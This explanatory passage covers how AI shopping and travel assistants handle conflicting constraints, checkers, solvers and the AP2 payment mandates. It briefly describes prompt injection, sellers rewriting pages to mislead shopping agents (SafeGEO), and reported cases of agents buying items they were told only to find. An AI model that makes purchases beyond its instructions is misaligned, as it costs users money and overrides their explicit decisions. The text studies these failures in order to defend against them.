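The middle column is the best test of whether a method can identify the user's priorities. In those cases, removing any of the requirements would leave at least one matching car, so only the conversation can show which removal the user would accept. Scoring each answer worked best, while the greedy method did worse than chance.

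The first column mostly tests whether the agent recorded the user's conditions correctly. Removing a condition works for only one of the four, and Kurmaz always made that one the least important. An agent that had recorded all four correctly could therefore find the answer by testing each removal, without knowing the user's priorities. The greedy method tests removals this way, yet it succeeded less than half the time. In 37% of these searches, it found cars without relaxing anything, which shows that the agent had missed or misread a condition during the conversation.

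Kurmaz then trained Qwen3-8B on four-fifths of the searches and tested it on the rest. When training scored the whole dialogue, the model relaxed the right condition in 56% of cases, up from 40% before training. It did so in 52% of cases, up from 44%, when training scored each answer instead. Scoring each answer also led the model to both relax the right condition and choose the intended car in 48% of cases, compared with 36% when training scored the whole dialogue.

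These percentages are consistent with a test of only 25 searches, in which 56% and 52% differ by a single search. With that mix of two and four conditions, choosing at random would be right about 34% of the time. The final test didn't include the greedy method. Part of the training taught the simulated user to state its preferences in a fixed format, so some of the improvement may come from clearer answers.

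Kurmaz tested only small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's leading assistants. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* showed that newer models usually recognise when a request can only be met by relaxing a requirement, but it didn't test whether they can infer what a user would rather give up.

When no option meets every requirement, offering two or three different compromises, starting with the one the user is most likely to accept, is safer than making one confident guess. The user can then choose, so the assistant doesn't have to guess perfectly. With PTIME, a scheduling assistant, an acceptable meeting time was usually among the first three options. But Berry and colleagues couldn't show that preferences collected from the user worked better than random ones, perhaps because people accepted the first suitable time.

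### How to report the conflict

When an assistant reports that no option meets every requirement, it should give the right reason, because the user will rely on that reason to decide what to change. *TREK* (2026), a travel benchmark, includes 267 impossible requests and requires agents to say why each one fails. In one example, a traveller wants to fly from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France on a budget of $8,400, but the database has no flight between them. If an agent blamed the budget, the traveller might raise it and still find no flight.

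*OmniSmartHome* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control household devices, also checks what the agent says about its own actions. The answer must state clearly that the agent didn't carry out the request, give the right reason, and match the tool results. The answer fails if it claims the agent changed or scheduled anything towards the request.

These standards don't require an alternative, but a shopping or travel assistant should offer one. The system in *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) proposes at least one relaxation for each conflict and favors the smallest change. It presents all the options together so the user can resolve every conflict in one reply. It then checks the revised request and repeats the process if a conflict remains.

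For the user with the dog, a good message might read:

"I couldn't find a hotel that meets all four conditions. The problem is the combination of price, distance and breakfast. These three hotels accept dogs and miss only one condition each. Hotel E costs $140 and is 300 m from the station, but has no breakfast. Hotel G costs $130 with breakfast, but is 1.2 km away. Hotel F is 200 m away with breakfast, but costs $175, which is $25 over your limit. I haven't booked anything. Would one of these work?"

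If she chooses F, she has approved $175 for that hotel only. If F sells out, the assistant should ask again before booking another room above $150.

### Conditions the assistant must not offer to relax

Relaxing the least important condition works only if the user can rank every condition and would give up any of them if necessary. A user with a nut allergy wouldn't give up the condition that dinner contain no nuts. Suppose an assistant orders dinner using weights of 0.4 for no nuts, 0.3 for delivery by seven, 0.2 for a price under $40 and 0.1 for Thai food. As long as nothing matches, it drops the Thai food, then the price limit, then the delivery time, and finally the no-nuts condition. A higher weight for the allergy doesn't prevent this, because weights only set the order in which conditions are dropped.

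AWARE-US keeps the car's make and other basic features fixed but lets the agent drop any other condition, including ones the user calls required. That does little harm in a test about cars, but dropping the wrong condition in a request about food or medicine could injure someone.

The assistant therefore needs to record what it may do with each condition separately from how important the condition is:

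| Mark | Example | If the condition is in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No nuts, because of an allergy | Keep it and never suggest dropping it |
| Needs approval | $150 a night at most | Propose a specific change and wait |
| Flexible | Near the station if possible | Trade it off and tell the user |

An assistant should treat allergies, access needs, legal rules and other people's requirements as fixed unless the user changes them, for example because the guest with the allergy has cancelled. The assistant shouldn't suggest changing them. But it shouldn't treat every limit as fixed, because it could then find no options for a user who would gladly pay $5 over budget.

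QuickXplain can handle fixed conditions by placing them in what Rodler calls the *background*. They stay in force during every search, and the method looks for a conflict only among the other conditions. If the fixed conditions already rule out every option, the method returns an empty set, which means changing the other conditions won't help. The assistant can then run the method on the fixed conditions alone to find which of them conflict.

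Suppose a user needs a cake for tonight. One guest is allergic to nuts and another to eggs, and the user would prefer a chocolate cake under $40. The assistant finds no cake free of both nuts and eggs at any price or in any flavor. Suggesting a higher budget would waste the user's time, and suggesting a cake with "only traces" of nuts would be dangerous.

If an assistant finds no cake that is safe for two guests with different allergies, it should say so and explain that price and flavor aren't the reason. It should also list the shops it checked and say that it hasn't ordered anything. It should distinguish a cake that contains nuts from one whose listing doesn't mention them, because a call to the bakery might settle whether the unlisted one contains nuts. It can then offer to search more shops or look for another dessert, such as a sorbet, that is safe for both guests.

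## Can limits be enforced by something other than the model?

A language model may break a limit it has understood, but a program that checks prices against a $150 cap will reject a $165 hotel room every time. Designers can therefore have ordinary software enforce the limits and use the model for work that software does badly, such as reading the request or judging whether a hotel sounds quiet.

The common design has three steps:

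1. A model sorts the request into hard constraints and soft preferences, and gives each preference a weight.
2. A program checks every option against the hard constraints and removes those that fail.
3. The model, or a separate LLM judge, scores the remaining options on the preferences.

In terms of the scoring formula, the program works out the feasible set F, and the model supplies the weights and scores.

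### What the model writes down

*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for the first step. The paper studies how sellers can mislead shopping agents by rewriting their web pages, so the study needed a record of what each shopper had asked for. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 turns a query into a list of hard constraints and a list of soft preferences. Each hard constraint gets a short description, the product attribute it concerns and the required value. Each soft preference gets a weight instead of a required value, and the weights add up to 1.

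One of their queries asks for noise-canceling headphones for long flights. With an invented budget of $250 and invented weights, the record would look roughly like this:

| List | Description | Attribute | Required value or weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Price under $250 | price | below 250 |
| Hard | Battery lasts at least 30 hours | battery life | 30 or more |
| Hard | Connects to two devices at once | multipoint | yes |
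| Soft | Comfortable on long flights | comfort | 0.6 |
| Soft | Decent microphones for calls | microphone quality | 0.4 |

The prompt forbids the model to add requirements that buyers of such products usually have, or to infer needs the user didn't state. This guards against the over-strict reading, but if a user writes "my father uses a wheelchair" without explicitly asking for step-free access, a model that follows the prompt closely could leave it out. The weights have the opposite problem, because the model usually has to make them up.

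Once the record exists, ranking the products is mechanical. Let φ be 1 if a product meets every hard constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be its overall score. Product i ranks above product j when:

**(φ(i), U(i)) > (φ(j), U(j))**

This is a strict priority order, with φ compared first. U also includes the share of hard constraints that a product meets, so if no product is feasible, those that miss fewer constraints tend to come first.

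To check the records, two people sorted the requirements in 60 of the queries themselves. They found the same 180 hard requirements as GPT-5.5. This was easy because the researchers had written "need" before the requirements and "prefer" before the wishes, a distinction ordinary users don't mark so consistently.

Agreement was lower on whether a product met a requirement. Across 540 cases, GPT-5.5 agreed with one person on 79% and the other on 75%, and the two people agreed with each other on 77%. Most of the disagreements were in cases where the evidence was inconclusive, for example because no source confirmed the feature.

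A program that checks for "30 hours or more" depends on the battery figure it is given, and sellers have an incentive to overstate it. The shopping agents in Wen and colleagues' tests read product pages and reviews without seeing the structured record. When the researchers rewrote a single seller's page to promote a flawed product, the share of top recommendations that broke a hard constraint rose by up to 63.8 percentage points. A checker that relied on the seller's page would have passed one transcription tool because the page listed single sign-on in the cheapest plan, although the official pricing table showed that the plan didn't include it.

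The best defense the researchers tried was to make the agent list the evidence for and against each product before ranking them. This cut the rate at which the promoted product reached the top three by up to 39.2 points, but it didn't eliminate the effect of the promotion. Their own fact-gathering prompt is stricter, telling the model to prefer official specifications to marketing copy and to leave a value empty when no source clearly confirms it. A shopping assistant could follow the same rules and treat an empty value as "unknown", so that it doesn't count an unconfirmed feature as meeting a requirement.

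### Letting the user do the sorting

In *U-Define*, the planning tool mentioned earlier, the user decides which rules are hard. An earlier version had a slider for how strictly to enforce each rule, but users didn't know which number to choose or what it would change. Making every rule hard was too rigid, because people want some rules to adapt to circumstances. The researchers settled on two labels because people who struggle with numeric weights can easily say whether something is a "must" or a "should".

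Suppose a parent is planning a family trip to Venice. A hard rule might be that the children wear flotation devices in the water, and a soft one that the days have a relaxed pace. The system then works as follows:

1. A small language model translates each hard rule into *linear temporal logic*, a notation for what must always hold, must happen at some point, or must come before something else.
2. The system translates the result back into plain language, and the user accepts it or deletes it and tries again.
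3. GPT-4 writes three candidate plans and converts each into a form that software can check.
4. A *model checker* goes through every state in the plan and lists the hard rules it breaks. (The "model" here is the formal description of the plan, not an AI model.)
5. An LLM judge gives each plan one to five stars for the soft preferences and explains its rating.

*U-Define* reports broken hard rules but doesn't block the plans that break them. It lists the plan with the fewest broken hard rules first, shows the user when a plan breaks a rule, and includes the broken rule in its next prompt. That is reasonable for a draft itinerary, but an agent that is about to pay for something needs a check that can stop the payment.

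### How good was the translation?

The researchers compared the system's translations of 36 hard rules, all written by study participants, with translations of their own. The 83% accuracy they report is the character-by-character similarity between the two texts, not the share of rules the system translated correctly. By this measure, "price <= 150" and "price >= 150" are 92% similar, although they set opposite limits.

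They list 13 cases where the system used a wrong name for something, four where it added needless detail to a name, and four where it left out a logical connection. If each error was in a different rule, 21 of the 36 translations were flawed.

Many of these errors would look trivial to a person. For a rule about packing phone chargers, the system wrote "mom_external_battery_charger" where the researchers had "mom_takes_battery_charger". But a program that looks for one name won't find the other, so it can report a breach that never happened. The missing connections are more dangerous. One rule required someone to give the cook a snack during the cooking, but the translation only required someone to give a snack at some point, so a plan with a snack after dinner would have passed.

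Converting the plans went better. Across three plans totaling 55 steps, the researchers found three errors, such as a step for dicing tomatoes that the system recorded as mixing. Text similarity was 97.4%.

*U-Define* ran on GPT-4 and a model with 7 billion parameters, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. Few other studies give an error rate for this step, though Kurmaz's small model missed or misread a condition in at least 37% of one set of car searches.

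### What people made of the two labels

In the first user study, 12 people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each tried four versions of the system: one with both hard and soft constraints, one with only soft constraints, one with only hard constraints, and one with neither. The table compares the full version with the other three.

| Compared with | Ratings of the full version | Rounds of adjusting constraints |
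|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | Higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction | Fewer |
| Hard only | Higher for usefulness and satisfaction | More |
| Soft only | No significant difference | Fewer |

Only the last row tests the checker, since the soft-only version lacked it. Adding the checker saved people some work but didn't measurably raise their ratings. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured what people thought of the plans, not how often the final plans followed the rules.

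The interviews help explain the ratings. Each run of the model checker took about three minutes, so people who had only hard rules made few changes after their first plan. Participants tended not to mind when a soft preference went unmet, but six were especially frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or failed to notice a breach. One described a rule that the system kept missing as a "deal breaker". The star ratings were also confusing, because the judge could give five stars to a plan that broke hard rules.

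Five participants moved a preference to the hard list after a plan had ignored it. This is understandable, but the label then no longer shows what the user would refuse. If a family marks "a relaxed pace" as hard because the first plan was hectic, the system may reject a later plan because of one busy morning the family would have enjoyed. The system can therefore still apply a preference too strictly when users label their own conditions.

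The second study had six professionals with 3 to 32 years of experience. They planned tasks from their own work, such as a graduation ceremony and a bathroom renovation. Five found the system useful. They relied mostly on hard rules, for things like budgets, deadlines and permits, and often left the soft list blank.

The checker couldn't handle many of their rules. Temporal logic suits a rule about order, such as "paint the walls before installing the toilet", but not "stay within a $3500 budget", which requires arithmetic, or a rule that permits need a month for approval, which requires tracking dates. Checks failed more often than in the first study, and the professionals rated the system's performance lower than the first group had. Spending limits are the most common hard constraint in shopping and travel, and a few lines of ordinary code could check them.

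All six also struggled to remember and type in the many rules they normally follow without thinking. The system lacked their background knowledge, and took "one year" to mean twelve months when a university manager meant a nine-month academic year. The researchers suggest templates for common rules and saved user profiles. They also recommend telling users which part of a rule the checker couldn't verify, so that nobody mistakes an unchecked condition for a proven one.

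### Handing the whole plan to a solver

A checker can only reject bad plans. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) describes a system that also uses software to produce good ones. A language model breaks a travel request into steps and writes code for each step. The code goes to an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist.

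Suppose a traveler has $800 for a flight and three nights in a hotel. The flights cost $300 and $420, and the hotels cost $110 and $190 a night. The code would state:

**flight + 3 × hotel ≤ 800**

The cheaper hotel fits with either flight, for a total of $630 or $750. The more expensive one fits with neither, as the totals would be $870 and $990. The solver considers the flight and the hotel together, so it can't choose a flight that leaves too little money for the hotel. That kind of mistake occurred in the furniture case, which Jiang and colleagues also solved with a program. If the budget were $600, the solver would prove that no combination fits, and the system would then try to repair the plan with the user. Many solvers can also identify a group of conditions that conflict, though the group isn't always minimal.

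To handle soft preferences, the code must also give the solver a goal, such as the lowest price or the highest weighted score. Without one, the solver could return the $750 trip instead of the $630 one. A wish for a quiet hotel also has to be turned into a number before the solver can use it.

Models have improved a great deal since the paper came out in April 2024, but some newer systems, such as Bui and colleagues', still leave the budget to ordinary software. Current agents can also write and run such programs themselves, but software guarantees a limit only if every plan has to pass through it. Claude Code could write and run these programs in the TravelEval tests and still often went over budget.

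### A checker enforces what someone wrote down

Suppose a user writes, "Under $150 a night, please. The hotel should be step-free, my father uses a wheelchair." Because of the word "should", the model records step-free access as a soft preference with a weight of 0.3. The program then checks a $120 hotel with six steps at the entrance. The hotel passes because it is under $150, and the assistant tells the user that it meets all her requirements. The check has given her more reason to trust a wrong answer.

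The program won't catch an over-strict reading either, because it enforces a wish that the model has recorded as hard.

Even if the checking program itself is perfect, three things have to go right before it catches a breach. The model must record the condition as hard, the translation into code must be correct, and the facts about the option must be true. If errors at the three stages are independent, the chance of catching a breach is roughly:

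**P(recorded as hard) × P(translated correctly) × P(facts correct)**

With invented figures of 97%, 95% and 90%, the result is about 83%. A faster or more powerful checker wouldn't raise that figure. Better sources of facts would help most in this example, because that stage fails most often.

An easy safeguard is to show the user the record before the search starts: "I'll only consider hotels under $150 a night. I'll prefer step-free ones." The user can then correct "prefer" if step-free access is a requirement. Zheng and colleagues found that people often overlook breaches, so the summary has to be short.

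### Limits that the payment system checks

Software outside the assistant can also enforce a limit. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, is now continuing the work. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes it as infeasible to prevent *prompt injection*, in which text on a web page or elsewhere gives an agent instructions its user never intended. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and has other companies' software check what it does.

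The protocol records the user's authorization in signed documents called *mandates*. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what method, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Older descriptions use different names, such as "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate," which appeared on an earlier version of AP2's home page.

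If the user is present, she sees the final basket and approves it. The more interesting case is a user who asks the agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and then goes to bed:

1. The agent drafts *open* mandates that list the conditions for the purchase.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows her the conditions, and she confirms them, for example with a fingerprint.
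3. When the agent finds a match, it signs *closed* mandates for that exact basket and amount.
4. The merchant checks the basket against the conditions in the open Checkout Mandate. The provider of the payment credentials, such as a digital wallet, checks the amount against the open Payment Mandate.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses AI agents for other work. If a company's software doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat the condition as failed. The merchant can then ask the user to come back and approve the purchase directly.

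Enforcing a limit outside the model keeps it in force even if the model loses the instruction during a long conversation, as Summer Yue's email agent lost her instruction to wait. A shopping agent that lost a $100 cap this way could still put $120 shoes in the basket, but a payment system that enforced the cap would reject the purchase.

### What a spending cap can and can't express

The documentation defines a small set of conditions for mandates. The table gives an example of the main ones.

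| Condition | What it can express |
|---|---|
| Amount range | This payment may be at most $450 |
| Budget and recurrence | One payment a month, up to 12 times, and no more than $1,000 in all |
| Line items | One pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks |
| Allowed merchants | Only these two shops |
| Execution date | Pay between March 31 and April 30 |

Every one of these is a hard constraint. A mandate can accept red or blue shoes, but it can't record that the user likes red better. This is sensible, because a payment company needs a yes or a no. But it means a mandate limits the harm a bad choice can do without making the choice better. AP2's documentation similarly describes the conditions as a bound on the worst case if malicious text leads the agent to a poor purchase.

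Even a price limit can change when it is converted into a payment cap. For a three-night stay, "$150 a night at most" becomes a cap of $450 on the payment. Unless another condition fixes the length of the stay, the same cap would allow two nights at $225. The cap also can't cover a city tax that the hotel collects at the desk. A budget counts only the payments under its own mandate, so a user who signs one mandate for $500 of travel and another for $500 of clothes has authorized $1,000 in total.

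The standard set has no dedicated condition for other limits, such as "no nuts". Someone who can't eat nuts could instead approve a list of safe products. Developers may define new conditions, but a merchant whose software doesn't recognise them will refuse the purchase or send it back to the user.

A coding error can also change a person's limit. The definition of the amount range gives the maximum in cents, but the example beneath it reads 100.50. A developer who followed the example's format and wrote 150.00 for a $150 limit would create a limit of $1.50, and every hotel would be too expensive. The opposite mistake is worse, because a program that read 15000 cents as dollars would allow a payment of $15,000.

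A cap on each payment doesn't stop an agent from paying twice. The rules forbid an agent from using an open mandate for a second basket unless the first attempt failed. Payment companies may reject overlapping requests, but the documentation doesn't require them to, so this protection depends partly on the agent's own software.

The protocol also doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, which is the step where the distinction between limits and wishes matters most. If the user says $150 and the agent drafts a mandate for $250, the only safeguard is that she reads the confirmation screen.

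### Who pays when an agent overspends?

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Aashis Luitel, Fortune, August 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

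When an agent buys something it was told not to buy, the cause may be a permission that the user gave weeks earlier. That permission still lets the agent check out, while today's instruction stays within the provider's systems. In a similar case, Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator only to find eggs, and it bought them for $31.

Luitel proposes turning the request into limits that other companies can enforce. For the shirt, the agent could search for 15 minutes, but it couldn't buy anything or give another agent the power to buy. The user would approve these limits before the agent started. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the US standards institute, NIST, to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority. But as Fortune explains,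 the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the records of all the companies involved.

AP2 can provide much of that link if all the companies use it. Its signed records are evidence, though, and evidence doesn't entitle anyone to a refund. AP2's specification leaves the handling of disputes to others. According to the documentation, a card network could compare the signed mandate with the disputed purchase to help decide who is accountable. Whether this would help the user depends on what went wrong:

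| What happened | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| The agent paid $165 under a $150 cap, and no company refused | Someone failed to carry out a required check |
| The user said $150 but approved a mandate for $250 | She authorized up to $250 |
| The room cost $140 but had steps at the door, and the mandate covered only the price | The purchase was within the limits |
| The agent used a saved card at a shop that doesn't use AP2 | There is no mandate to compare |

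Only the first record clearly supports the user. The second could count against her because she has signed a limit she never meant to set.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) reports that, for now, the user usually bears the loss. In it, Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, argues that banks hold customers responsible once those customers have authorized an AI to act. The article names American Express as the only credit card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. It relies on one executive's account and cites no law or card terms, so for a user who has lost money, it is still worth disputing the charge and checking her bank's terms.

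Painter suggests a much simpler spending cap, a separate bank account with a limited balance. If the account holds $450 and the bank doesn't allow overdrafts, the agent can't spend more than $450 from it, even if it misunderstands the request. But it could still spend $300 on a room instead of $150. Painter also suggests giving the agent read-only access, so that it can find the room but the user has to pay.
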